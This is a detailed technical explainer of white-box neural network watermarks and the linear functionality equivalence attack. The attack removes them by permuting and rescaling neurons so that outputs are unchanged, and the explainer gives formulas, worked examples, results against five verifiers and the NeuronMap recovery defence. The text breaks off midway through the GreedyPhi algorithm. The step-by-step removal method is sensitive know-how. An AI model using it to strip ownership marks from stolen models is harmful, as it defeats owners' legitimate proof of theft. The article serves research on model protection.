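# Removing neural network watermarks with linear transforms that leave the model's outputs unchanged

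## How a watermark is read from a model's weights and activations

A neural network watermark is a mark of ownership that a developer puts into a model, usually during training, to recognise stolen copies. Training a good model takes data, hardware and skilled people, but a thief can copy the finished files in minutes. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed what they believed was the first such scheme, adapting the idea from the watermarks that publishers hide in images, audio and video.

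Two models are functionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input. Any ordinary network has an enormous number of functionally equivalent versions with different weights. Some watermarks can be read only from the version the owner trained. A thief can switch to another version without losing performance, and the ownership check will then extract noise instead of the watermark.

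### Layers, and the order of their neurons

A network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes another list on. Li, Wang and Liew (2023), in *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, write a typical layer like this:

$$\mathrm{Cap}(x) = \beta + \gamma \times \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) - E}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. It then applies ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The rest of the formula is an optional normalisation step, where $E$ and $V$ are a mean and a variance recorded during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. Many networks normalise before the activation function instead. Each row of $W$, together with the matching entries of $b$, $E$, $V$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, makes up one neuron.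 A layer's response is the set of numbers it produces on a given set of inputs.

A file has to store the neurons of a layer in some order, but the order doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output 3 and 5, and a neuron in the next layer computes 2×3 + 4×5 = 26. Swapping the two neurons, and the weights 2 and 4 to match, gives 4×5 + 2×3, which is still 26. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10<sup>89</sup> possible orders, all of which give the same output. The same is true of the convolutional layers of image networks, where each neuron is a filter, a small block of weights that slides across the image.

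### Black-box and white-box marks

The owner of a model reads a black-box watermark from the model's answers. The owner trains the model to give odd, prearranged labels to a secret set of trigger inputs, later sends those inputs to a suspect service, and counts how many of the odd labels come back. The owner can do this over the internet without anyone's permission. The attacks discussed here can't remove this kind of watermark, because they leave every output unchanged, including the answers to the triggers.

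A white-box watermark sits in the weights or the internal activations, so the checker must have the model's files. It can hold a longer message than a mark that can be checked without those files. For some years researchers also thought white-box marks were much harder to remove, because disturbing a model's internals enough to erase them tended to ruin its accuracy. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the white-box schemes into three kinds according to how the verifier works. The verifier is the procedure that extracts the mark and returns pass or fail. It reads weights in the first kind, reads responses in the second, and in the third uses a "passport", a secret input that controls a normalisation layer.

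### Reading the weights

The 2017 scheme hides a message of $T$ bits in one convolutional layer and reads it back in five steps. In the main experiments, the message was 256 bits long and the layer had 64 filters, each with a 3×3 block of weights for each of 64 input channels.

1. Average the weights over the 64 filters, which leaves a single 3×3×64 block.
2. Flatten the block into a list $w$ of 576 numbers.
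3. Multiply $w$ by a secret matrix $X$, which has one row per bit of the message. The owner fills $X$ with random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
4. Write 1 for every result that is zero or more, and 0 for every negative one.
5. Compare these bits with the owner's message.

Bit $j$ is 1 when $\sum_i X_{ji} w_i \geq 0$. If $w$ were just (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and row $j$ of $X$ were (1, 3, −0.5), the sum would be 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the bit would be 0.

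To embed the message, the owner fixes $X$ before training and adds a penalty to the training objective that grows whenever $Xw$ gives the wrong bits. Large networks have many more weights than they need, so training can usually satisfy the penalty without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Uchida and colleagues measured a test error of 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. When they instead wrote the mark directly into a trained model, the bits were correct only once the test error exceeded 10%. All 256 bits of the trained-in mark were still correct after they set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero.

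The 2017 method averages over the marked layer's filters in its first step because their order is arbitrary. But an entry's place in $w$ also depends on its input channel, and the input channels follow the order of the previous layer's neurons. Swapping two of those neurons therefore swaps entries of $w$ while the columns of $X$ stay where they were. The 2017 paper lists a related problem as future work: "network morphism" (reshaping a network while preserving its function), which it describes as a possibly severe attack but does not investigate. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mainstream verifiers as tied to parameters by their index, meaning their position in the file.

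### Scoring the result: BER and AUC

The bit error rate (BER) is the share of extracted bits that differ from the owner's message. If the message is 10110010 and the verifier extracts 10010110, two bits out of eight are wrong and the BER is 25%. The owner's claim succeeds when the BER falls below a threshold.

The worst result for an owner is a bit error rate (BER) of 50%. A rate of 100% would still be evidence of the watermark, because a message with every bit wrong is the original message inverted, which is as unlikely to occur by chance as a perfect match. Because the owner drew $X$ at random, the bits read from an unrelated model behave like tosses of a fair coin. Over 256 bits, that means 128 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 8. When Uchida and colleagues applied their verifier to an unmarked network, the BER was 0.531, which on 256 bits is 136 errors, well within the range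 expected by chance. A stolen copy with a BER near 50% therefore looks like an unrelated model. Relaxing the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold loose enough to identify the copy would also flag about half of all unrelated models.

Any threshold trades false accusations against missed thefts, as *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) points out for marks that a verifier either detects or doesn't. The AUC measures a verifier's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the verifier scores a marked model above an unrelated one. If three marked models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unrelated models score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the marked model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect verifier has an AUC of 1.0, and one that guesses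 has an AUC of 0.5. Calculating an AUC requires a set of marked models and a set of unrelated ones, whereas the BER describes a single extraction from a single model.

### Reading the responses

Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, put the watermark in the model's activations instead of its weights. They argued that this gives the owner more freedom in where to hide it, because activations, unlike weights, also depend on the input data. The owner picks one or more classes and trains the model so that the average activation on images of each chosen class encodes the message.

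Extraction follows Uchida's procedure but starts from a list of average neuron responses. The owner selects inputs from the chosen classes (1% of the training data, in the experiments), runs them through the suspect model, and records the response of the marked layer. Averaging over the inputs gives one number per neuron. The verifier multiplies this list by a secret random matrix, squashes each result into the range from 0 to 1, writes 1 for anything above 0.5, and computes the BER. The squashing function maps zero to 0.5, so each bit again depends only on the sign of the result before squashing. Each position in the list belongs to one neuron, so the extracted bits again depend on the order of the neurons.

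The mark survived further training, with a bit error rate of zero after 200 extra passes over the data on all three test networks. Two of the networks carried only 4 bits per chosen class, and the third carried 128. With one chosen class, an unrelated model would match a 4-bit message one time in sixteen, so a match would be weak evidence of ownership.

DeepSigns is an early scheme. A newer one, *RandMark* (2026), hides a message in the internal representations of visual foundation models, which are large image models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. It reads the message from many noisy copies of each image, producing a set of slightly different messages that can be tested statistically.

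### Passports

The third kind of white-box mark was a response to forgery. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that a thief could forge a second mark without altering the owner's. They froze the weights of a marked model and searched for a new secret matrix that would decode those weights into a message of the thief's choosing. The search took about 50 seconds, and the forged 256-bit marks passed verification every time, so the owner and the thief could each present a valid mark as proof of ownership.

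Passport layers tie the watermark to the model's accuracy. In an ordinary normalisation step, training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ directly, whereas a passport layer computes both by running secret inputs, called passports, through its own convolutional weights and averaging the outputs. The model works normally with the right passports, but with forged ones its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 10%, which is equivalent to guessing among ten classes. Training also makes each scale factor positive or negative according to the owner's message, so the verifier can read the signs of $\gamma$ bit by bit as a signature.

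Users don't want to handle passports, so in two of the three versions that Fan and colleagues proposed, the owner ships a model with plain normalisation layers and keeps the passport layers private. In a dispute, the owner puts the secret layers back into the suspect model, then checks the signature and whether the accuracy holds. Their design needed group normalisation, a less common type of layer that often reduces accuracy somewhat. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, removed that restriction by using separate means and variances for the public and secret branches. On CIFAR-10, their version of ResNet-18, a common image network, scored 94.25% as shipped and 93.66% with the passports in place. When they ran Fan and colleagues' 2019 design with the usual batch normalisation, it scored 21.99% as shipped. Passport schemes are still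 being developed, and *CHIP* (2025) starts from the same pairing of a public and a secret branch.

Swapping a secret layer into someone else's model relies on the two still being compatible. A passport has one channel for each input channel of its layer, in the owner's order.

### The dispute and the attacker

In Li and colleagues' account, the owner registers a digital signature of the secret key and the verifier, either with a judge or on a distributed ledger, well before any theft is discovered. The registration date gives some protection against forgery, since a key produced after the model was already in circulation proves very little. When the owner finds a suspect model, they give the judge the key, the verifier, and the model's location. The judge obtains access to the model independently, runs the verifier, and announces the result. The owner keeps the original model, and the judge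 does not need a copy to compare with the suspect one.

Yan and colleagues describe how an owner may first collect black-box evidence by querying the suspect service, and only then get white-box access to the model's files through law enforcement. Until then, the thief can change the files in any way.

The relevant threat model, which defines what the attacker can do, comes from *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022). The attacker has an illegal copy of the model, can see every parameter, and wants to remove the watermark while keeping the model's performance intact. They don't know how the owner embeds or extracts the watermark. They are also assumed to have no training data, not even similar data, because someone with the right data could legally train their own model and would not need to steal one. The 2023 paper adds that the attacker would rather not pay for any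 training. The published attacks differ a little on what the attacker may change. Li and colleagues rule out changes to the architecture, whereas the 2023 attack adds neurons.

These conditions handicap the attacker, probably more than real conditions would, since researchers publish their watermarking schemes. They also exclude the older ways of removing a mark, which are fine-tuning, pruning and distillation. Each of these requires data or computation, or reduces accuracy. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, both black-box and white-box, against a large collection of such attacks. Every scheme failed against at least one attack, but removing the marks of all eleven required combining attacks, because no single attack from the literature worked on every scheme.

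## Reordering and rescaling neurons: the linear functionality equivalence attack

In their survey, Lukas and colleagues tried an attack they called feature permutation, which randomly reorders the neurons in a hidden layer. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged and takes almost no time. They designed it for DeepSigns, which was the only one of their eleven schemes that it defeated. But in 2023 Li and colleagues published a more general form in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, which they named the linear functionality equivalence attack. It defeated all five verifiers they tried, including Uchida's.

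### Three papers from 2021

*HufuNet* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed a watermark that is itself a small neural network. The owner trains it, hides its convolutional layers among the weights of the model to be protected, and keeps its last layer private. To check a suspect model, the owner extracts the hidden layers, joins them to the private one, and tests whether the reassembled network still recognises pictures of clothing. An intact network scored 92.32% on this test.

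Because this mark consists of raw weights in known places, Lv and colleagues worried about changes that preserve a model's function. They described three: reordering the channels of a layer, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by the same constant, and widening two adjacent layers without changing their combined effect. When they tried these on their own scheme in three image networks, reordering cut the reassembled network's score to between 8% and 18%, and rescaling cut it to between 14% and 26%. The protected models' accuracy didn't change. Lv and colleagues could repair the damage by comparing the suspect model with the owner's copy.

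Their rescaling used a single factor for each layer. That is enough to break a scheme that depends on the size of the weights, but it wouldn't change the bits that Uchida's verifier reads, because each bit depends only on whether a sum is positive or negative. Changing those bits by rescaling requires a different factor for each neuron.

Uchida's mark also survived the shuffling in Lukas and colleagues' survey, probably because they put it in the first convolutional layer. The marked layer had 432 weights in their CIFAR-10 model and 9,408 in their ImageNet model, which are the sizes of those networks' first convolutional layers (16 filters of 3×3×3 weights and 64 filters of 7×7×3). The input channels of a first layer are the red, green and blue of the picture, which an attacker can't reorder without changing the input. Reordering the filters doesn't affect the mark either, because Uchida's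 method averages over them.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, put the watermarks deeper, in the second and third layers of two ResNets. They tested Uchida's scheme, a passport scheme and two others. After they shuffled the neurons, the rate of correct verification over 1,000 trials was 0.0% for all four. They mainly proposed a way to restore the neurons' order, but noted that an attacker might defeat it by rescaling weights across layers. The 2023 paper examines that possibility.

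### The matrix φ

Li and colleagues compare their attack with geometric attacks on image watermarks, in which a pirate transforms a picture so that the detector no longer finds the mark, with almost no loss of image quality. They rule out changes to the architecture. They also rule out tampering with standard parts, such as reversing the sign of the activation function, because an examiner could easily notice and undo it.

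Take a layer that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ and a next layer that multiplies $h$ by its own weights $W'$. The attacker picks a square matrix $\phi$ with exactly one positive entry in each row and each column, and zeros everywhere else. If the entry in row $i$ is $k$ and stands in column $j$, then old neuron $j$ moves to place $i$ and its output grows by a factor of $k$. The attacker makes three replacements:

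$$W \to \phi W, \qquad b \to \phi b, \qquad W' \to W'\phi^{-1}$$

Before the activation function, the layer now produces $\phi z$ instead of $z = Wx + b$. Each entry of $\phi z$ is some old entry $z_j$ times a positive number $k$. Multiplying by a positive number never turns a negative value positive or the reverse, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(k z_j) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$. This holds for every neuron at once, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\phi z) = \phi\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The change has passed through the activation function intact, and the next layer cancels it:

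$$W'\phi^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\phi W x + \phi b) = W'\phi^{-1}\phi\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) = W'h$$

Matrices of this kind form a group, so their products and inverses are also of this kind. The attacker can therefore apply the change repeatedly, or attack every hidden layer at once with its own $\phi$. The weights of a middle layer then change from $W$ to $\phi_2 W \phi_1^{-1}$, where $\phi_2$ belongs to that layer and $\phi_1$ to the layer before it. Both matrices act on a mark in the weights, but only $\phi_2$ acts on a mark in the layer's responses.

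The attacker doesn't need to know which layer holds the mark or how the verifier works, because a random $\phi$ is enough. The attacker can put the neurons in any of a vast number of orders and scale each one by any positive number.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons with ReLU, one output and no biases. The hidden neurons' incoming weights are (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−2, 1), and the output weights are (1, −2, 4). Suppose the owner's verifier averages each hidden neuron's incoming weights, which gives (1.5, 1, −0.5), and multiplies these averages by a secret key with rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). (Uchida's verifier averages over the neurons instead, but this simpler one shows the effect in a single layer.) The results are 0.5, 0.5 and −2, so the message is 110.

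The attacker puts the third neuron first, followed by the first and the second, and scales them by 4, 0.5 and 2. As a matrix, that is

$$\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 4 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output weights move in the same way, but with division in place of multiplication: 4/4, 1/0.5 and −2/2, or (1, 2, −1).

| | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | (1, 2), (3, −1), (−2, 1) | (−8, 4), (0.5, 1), (6, −2) |
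| Output weights | (1, −2, 4) | (1, 2, −1) |
| Response to input (1, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 1.5, 4) |
| Output for (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Response to input (−1, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | (12, 0.5, 0) |
| Output for (−1, 1) | 13 | 13 |
| Average weight per neuron | (1.5, 1, −0.5) | (−2, 0.75, 2) |
| After multiplying by the key | 0.5, 0.5, −2 | −2.75, 2.75, 4 |
| Extracted bits | 110 | 011 |

Both outputs are the same as before, but two of the three watermark bits are now wrong. Either half of the attack also damages the watermark on its own. Reordering without scaling also gives 011, and scaling without reordering gives 010.

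Reordering alone can wreck a message, but scaling makes the damage harder to undo. An owner who still has the original model could try to match each neuron to its old place by the size of its weights or responses, and scaling changes those sizes. Scaling can also affect marks that reordering misses. When Uchida's mark is in the first layer, scaling the filters by different factors turns the plain average over them into a weighted one, which a single filter dominates if the factors are extreme.

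### Normalisation layers

The optional normalisation step, which comes after ReLU in Li and colleagues' formula, stores a mean $E$, a variance $V$, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each neuron. The attack has to change all four:

$$E \to \phi E, \qquad V \to \phi^2 V, \qquad \gamma \to \phi\gamma, \qquad \beta \to \phi\beta$$

Here $\phi^2$ is $\phi$ with each entry squared, because a variance grows with the square of the scale. For a neuron with ReLU output $a$ and scaling factor $k$, the normalised output becomes

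$$k\beta + k\gamma \times \frac{ka - kE}{\sqrt{k^2 V}} = k\left(\beta + \gamma \times \frac{a - E}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

This is $k$ times the old output, which is the input the next layer requires. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a paper on learning from the weights of other networks, states that when channels are reordered, their means, variances, scales and shifts must move with them.

The factor applied to the weights cancels inside the fraction. Only the factor on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ reaches the next layer, and the two factors can differ. An attacker could multiply a neuron's weights, bias and mean by 7 and its variance by 49 without having to change $\gamma$, $\beta$ or the next layer. In a normalised network, the attacker can therefore choose two scaling factors per neuron instead of one.

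### Convolutions, shortcuts and recurrent networks

In a convolutional layer, the attack can move a whole filter or multiply all its weights by one number, but it can't rearrange the weights inside the 3×3 block, because each corresponds to a position in the picture. It then reorders the next layer's input channels to match and divides their weights by the same numbers. The number of free scaling factors therefore equals the number of channels, however many pixels each channel covers, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*.

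Residual networks, such as the ResNets, are more restrictive. A residual block adds its own input $x$ to the output of the layers inside it, so that it computes $R(x) = x + f_2(f_1(x))$. If an attacker doubled one neuron of $f_2$, the sum would contain the old $x$ plus twice the new part, and no later layer could separate them. Li and colleagues get round this by making $x$ carry the same change:

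$$\phi R(x) = \phi x + \phi f_2\big(f_1(\phi^{-1}\phi x)\big)$$

The attacker applies $\phi$ in a layer before the residual block. The block's first layer cancels it and the last layer applies it again, so both the shortcut and the output added to it carry the same transform. In a chain of such blocks, every block has to pass on the same $\phi$. The outputs of the layers inside a block aren't added to the shortcut, so each of these layers can have its own transform. If a shortcut contains a layer, the attacker can choose a new $\phi$ and apply it at the end of both paths. Shortcuts thus reduce the number of available transforms, but the attack still makes a watermark in a residual block's output unreadable.

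Lv and colleagues thought that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, were immune. They gave two reasons: the sigmoid activation function rules out scaling, and the weights of an LSTM "must be in order". Li and colleagues' treatment of the GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, shows that the second reason is wrong. A GRU keeps a list of numbers $h$, its state, and updates it for each new input, such as the next word of a sentence:

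$$z_t = \sigma(W_z[h_{t-1}, x_t]), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r[h_{t-1}, x_t])$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h[r_t * h_{t-1}, x_t]), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) * h_{t-1} + z_t * \tilde h_t$$

The symbol $*$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The two gates, $z_t$ and $r_t$, control how much of the old state survives. Because the state feeds back into the same layer, the weights must permute their output and undo that permutation in the old state they receive. In all three weight matrices, the part $U$ that multiplies the old state becomes $\phi U \phi^{-1}$, and the part $Q$ that multiplies the new input becomes $\phi Q$. The starting state $h_0$ becomes $\phi h_0$. Every gate entry then lines up with its state entry at each step. The same argument works for an LSTM if all its gates get the same permutation. This part of the attack is proved but has not been tested,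 since none of the six networks in the paper's experiments is recurrent.

### Is this group the largest possible?

Li and colleagues also claim that their group is complete, meaning that no larger group of invertible matrices would preserve every network's function in this way. In their proof, they consider two ways of enlarging it. One is to multiply a neuron's value by zero or a negative number before ReLU. This fails because ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron that used to output 3 would output 0. The other is to add one neuron's value to another's. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −1 before ReLU, and the attacker replaces the first value with their sum. After ReLU, the layer outputs (2, 0). The values 5 and −3 would also give (2, 0), so whether the original output was (3, 0) or (5, 0) cannot be recovered from the next layer's input.

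The claim is correct for changes made before ReLU, and Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) had already published the exact group in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For several activation functions $\sigma$, they worked out which invertible matrices $A$ have a matrix $B$ such that $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. For ReLU, the only such matrices combine a permutation with positive scaling. The sigmoid allows only permutations, and a layer with no activation function allows any invertible matrix.

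They also transformed one layer of a small image network, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers to compensate. The network lost much less accuracy when the transform was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation, which mixes neurons together.

Deng and colleagues extended the result from matrices to any sufficiently smooth rule for rewriting a network's weights. Their result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU and no normalisation. If a rule preserves the function of every such network of a given shape, it must consist of reordering and positive scaling.

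But a thief has only one model, and a change may preserve that model's outputs even if it wouldn't preserve those of every model. For example, some neurons always output zero, so their outgoing weights can take any values. In one ResNet-50, Li, Wang and Zhu found that about 2% of the neurons in the layers they examined output only zero. A thief with no data would have trouble confirming that such a neuron outputs zero for every possible input, so this freedom is probably of little practical use.

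The completeness claim is too strong in two places. Li and colleagues write that the group shrinks to permutations for activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. But tanh is odd, meaning that $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so an attacker can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias, which flips the sign of its output, and then flip the signs of its outgoing weights to compensate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such transforms, credits this sign flip to a 1993 paper. It also works in a GRU, where the state comes from a tanh. The attacker flips the sign of a state entry by flipping the signs of the weights that produce its candidate $\tilde h_t$. The attacker also flips the sign of every weight that multiplies that entry, including those in the gates, so the gates keep their values.

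Even the sigmoid allows a similar transform, though not a linear one. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias leaves the model's outputs unchanged if we also flip the signs of its outgoing weights and add their old values to the next layer's biases.

The other exception arises in Li and colleagues' own formula, which applies normalisation after ReLU has already discarded the negative values. Reversing the signs of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for one neuron turns an output of 5 into −5. If the next layer's weight changes from 2 to −2, the product is 10 in both cases. With this layout, the matrices that the next layer can cancel may therefore contain negative entries as well as positive ones, although mixing neurons is still impossible. Their proof doesn't cover this case because it only considers sign changes made before ReLU. An owner who trusted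 the theorem and searched only for positive factors could miss a sign flip.

### Exact in algebra, approximate in a computer

Algebraically, the attacked network and the original compute the same function. Their outputs can still differ slightly because computers store numbers with limited precision, about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format.

Reordering neurons changes the order in which the next layer sums its inputs, and rounding makes that order matter. With only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Scaling also causes rounding, because a stored weight times 1.37 usually needs more digits than the format has. Scaling by a power of two is exact as long as the result stays within range, because computers store numbers in binary and only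 the exponent changes.

Lv and colleagues used powers of two from 2<sup>−18</sup> to 2<sup>18</sup>. The larger ones would be risky in the 16-bit format that many models use to save memory, because the largest number that format can hold is 65,504 and 2<sup>18</sup> is 262,144.

Differences in the last digit or two will change a classifier's answer only if two classes are almost tied. That fits the results of Li and colleagues, who measured a performance drop of 0.0 on all six networks. They measured accuracy or reconstruction loss, so the outputs were not necessarily identical to the last bit.

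A larger discrepancy can come from batch normalisation. Real implementations divide by $\sqrt{V + \epsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt{V}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues' formula leaves it out. If the attacker follows their updates and multiplies $V$ by $k^2$, the constant stays as it was, and the normalised output becomes

$$k\left(\beta + \gamma \times \frac{a - E}{\sqrt{V + \epsilon/k^2}}\right)$$

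For large $k$ this hardly matters. With a variance of 0.01 and the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, the normalised value is off by about 0.05% when $k = 100$. But when $k = 0.01$, $\epsilon/k^2$ is 0.1, ten times the variance itself, and the normalised value shrinks to less than a third of what it should be. Scaling many neurons this way would probably ruin the model.

The attacker can easily fix this by storing $k^2(V + \epsilon) - \epsilon$ as the new variance, which makes the sum under the root exactly $k^2$ times the old one. For very small $k$ the stored variance would be negative, which never happens in ordinary training, so a careful attacker would keep the factors on the weights at 1 or above. Reordering needs no such correction because $\epsilon$ is the same for every neuron.

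### What happened to five verifiers

Li and colleagues tested the attack on six networks, from LeNet, a 245-kilobyte network that recognizes handwritten digits, to a version of the language model RoBERTa of more than a gigabyte. The others were an image autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, a small Transformer trained as a language model, and two ResNets. For each network they trained 20 watermarked models and 20 unrelated ones. Each watermark covered two randomly chosen layers.

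Of the five verifiers, Uchida's uses the model's weights, while DeepSigns, MTLSign, DeepJudge-1 and DeepJudge-2 use its responses. MTLSign feeds in 400 coded images and trains a small classifier to produce the owner's labels from the responses. DeepJudge is a framework for comparing models rather than a watermark, but its tests work the same way as a verifier. DeepJudge-1 measures the distance between the suspect model's responses and the owner's stored ones, and DeepJudge-2 compares which neurons are active.

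Before the attack every verifier had an AUC of 1.00 on every network. After Li and colleagues had attacked both marked layers, the AUCs were as follows:

| Network | Uchida | MTLSign | DeepSigns | DeepJudge-1 | DeepJudge-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LeNet | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
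| ResNet-101 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The highest AUC is 0.59. With 20 models on each side, a verifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09, so every result except DeepJudge-1, from 0.40 to 0.59, is consistent with guessing. The attack took between a few seconds and two minutes per network.

Attacking only one of the two marked layers did less damage. The same four verifiers had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.85, since half of the mark was still in place. This gives an owner little protection, because a thief who doesn't know where the mark is can attack every layer.

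DeepJudge-1 behaves differently because it measures a distance, which has no upper limit. A verifier that counts wrong bits or labels can't do much worse than 50%, however much the attacker scales the neurons. In the small network above, the owner's stored response to the input (1, 1) would be (3, 2, 0). An unrelated model that responds with (1, 1, 2) would be at a distance of 3, while the attacked copy responds with (0, 1.5, 4), at a distance of about 5. If the attacker makes all three factors ten times larger, the copy's distance grows to about 42. The stolen copy is then farther from the owner's model than the unrelated model is. When that happens for every stolen copy, the verifier ranks every pair in the wrong order, and the AUC is 0.

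An AUC of 0 means that distance separates the two groups perfectly. Li and colleagues agree that a threshold could pick out attacked models by their unusually large distances, but they point out that this gives no evidence of ownership. Unlike a fully inverted message, a large distance contains no information specific to the owner, and anyone could produce one by rescaling a model they had trained themselves. The experiment compared attacked copies with unrelated models that nobody had rescaled. The separation would largely have disappeared if the unrelated models had been rescaled too. To prove ownership, the owner has to work out $\phi$ and undo it, which is the purpose of NeuronMap, the defence in the same paper.

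Li and colleagues don't state which transforms they applied to RoBERTa. They say their full group is meant for ReLU and its variants, but RoBERTa normally uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that they never mention. *Interfaces and Modules* lists GELU among the functions that allow no scaling except by 1. For example, GELU turns 1 into 0.841, but if an attacker doubles the input and halves the output, the result is 0.977, which is 16% too high. Li and colleagues also name the model as RoBERTa-large, although the marked layers have 768 and 3,072 neurons, which are the widths of RoBERTa-base.

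The performance drop of 0.0 suggests that Li, Wang and Zhu either only reordered RoBERTa's neurons or replaced its activation function. DeepJudge-1's AUC of 0.00 seems to point towards scaling instead, but it isn't decisive. The paper starts from a pre-trained RoBERTa, and if the unrelated models were fine-tuned from the same starting point, they would share its neuron order. Reordering alone could then put a stolen copy's responses further from the owner's than those of any unrelated model. Either way, reordering leaves the outputs unchanged with GELU, and their ResNet results suggest that it would have been enough.

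## Recovering the original neuron order with probe inputs

Li and colleagues published a defence, NeuronMap, in the same paper as the attack. The owner runs a set of probe inputs through the original model and records how each neuron in the marked layer responds. In a dispute, the judge runs the same probes through the suspect model, matches its neurons to the owner's records, and undoes the reordering and scaling. The ordinary verifier can then read the watermark.

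### Why responses are easier to match than weights

A thief who attacks every layer reorders and scales both the rows and columns of a middle layer's weight matrix. The entries in each row are then in an unknown order, each multiplied by an unknown factor, so a judge can't directly compare the row with the owner's original rows. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can undo the attack from the weights alone.

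Let $Y$ be the owner's recorded responses, with one row per neuron and one column per probe. After the attack, the same probes produce $Y^\phi = \phi Y$, where $\phi$ is the transform applied to the marked layer. Changes to earlier layers cancel out and don't affect these responses, and the columns keep their order because the owner fixed the order of the probes. The attack therefore only reorders and rescales the rows of $Y$.

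In the three-neuron network above, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are enough to identify the whole attack. The original rows are (3, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 3). In order, the attacked rows are (0, 12), which is four times the third original row; (1.5, 0.5), which is half the first; and (4, 0), which is twice the second. No other pairing works, because no original row is a multiple of another. The input (1, 1) alone would not be enough, since a response of 1.5 could be half of 3 or three quarters of 2.

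### Estimating φ by least squares

If there are as many probes as neurons and $Y$ has an inverse, the judge can solve for $\phi$ directly. With many more probes than neurons, the judge can use the least-squares estimate, which is the matrix that brings $\hat\phi Y$ as close as possible to $Y^\phi$:

$$\hat\phi = Y^\phi Y^{-1} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat\phi = Y^\phi Y^T (Y Y^T)^{-1}$$

Both formulas need at least as many probes as neurons. Li and colleagues used at most 100 probes, and ten of the twelve layers they marked had more than 100 neurons.

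The formulas also fail if the thief has fine-tuned the model. Suppose we add a third probe, (1, −1), to the example. The original neurons respond to it with 0, 4 and 0, so $Y$ now has an inverse and the first formula returns $\phi$ exactly. But if fine-tuning has changed just one response of the second attacked neuron, from 1.5 to 1.6, the formula gives about (0.533, 0, −0.011) for the second row of $\hat\phi$, which should be (0.5, 0, 0). The small negative number would mean that this neuron is a mixture of two original ones. No attack of this kind produces such a matrix, and the judge can't undo it, because applying ReLU to a mixture of neurons doesn't generally give the same mixture of their outputs.

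### The matching algorithm

Li and colleagues therefore match the neurons one at a time, so that each attacked neuron corresponds to exactly one original. Their algorithm, GreedyPhi, works as follows:

1. If the suspect layer has fewer neurons than the original, because the thief removed some, add rows of zeros to $Y^\phi$ until the sizes agree.
2. Set $\hat\phi$ to the identity matrix, which stands for no change.
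3. Take the first row of $Y^\phi$ and call it $a$.
4. For each row $y$ of $Y$ that has no match yet, compute $\beta = (a \cdot y)/(y \cdot y)$. This is the factor that brings $y$ closest to $a$.
5. Compute the remaining difference, $d = \lVert a - \beta y \rVert^2$.
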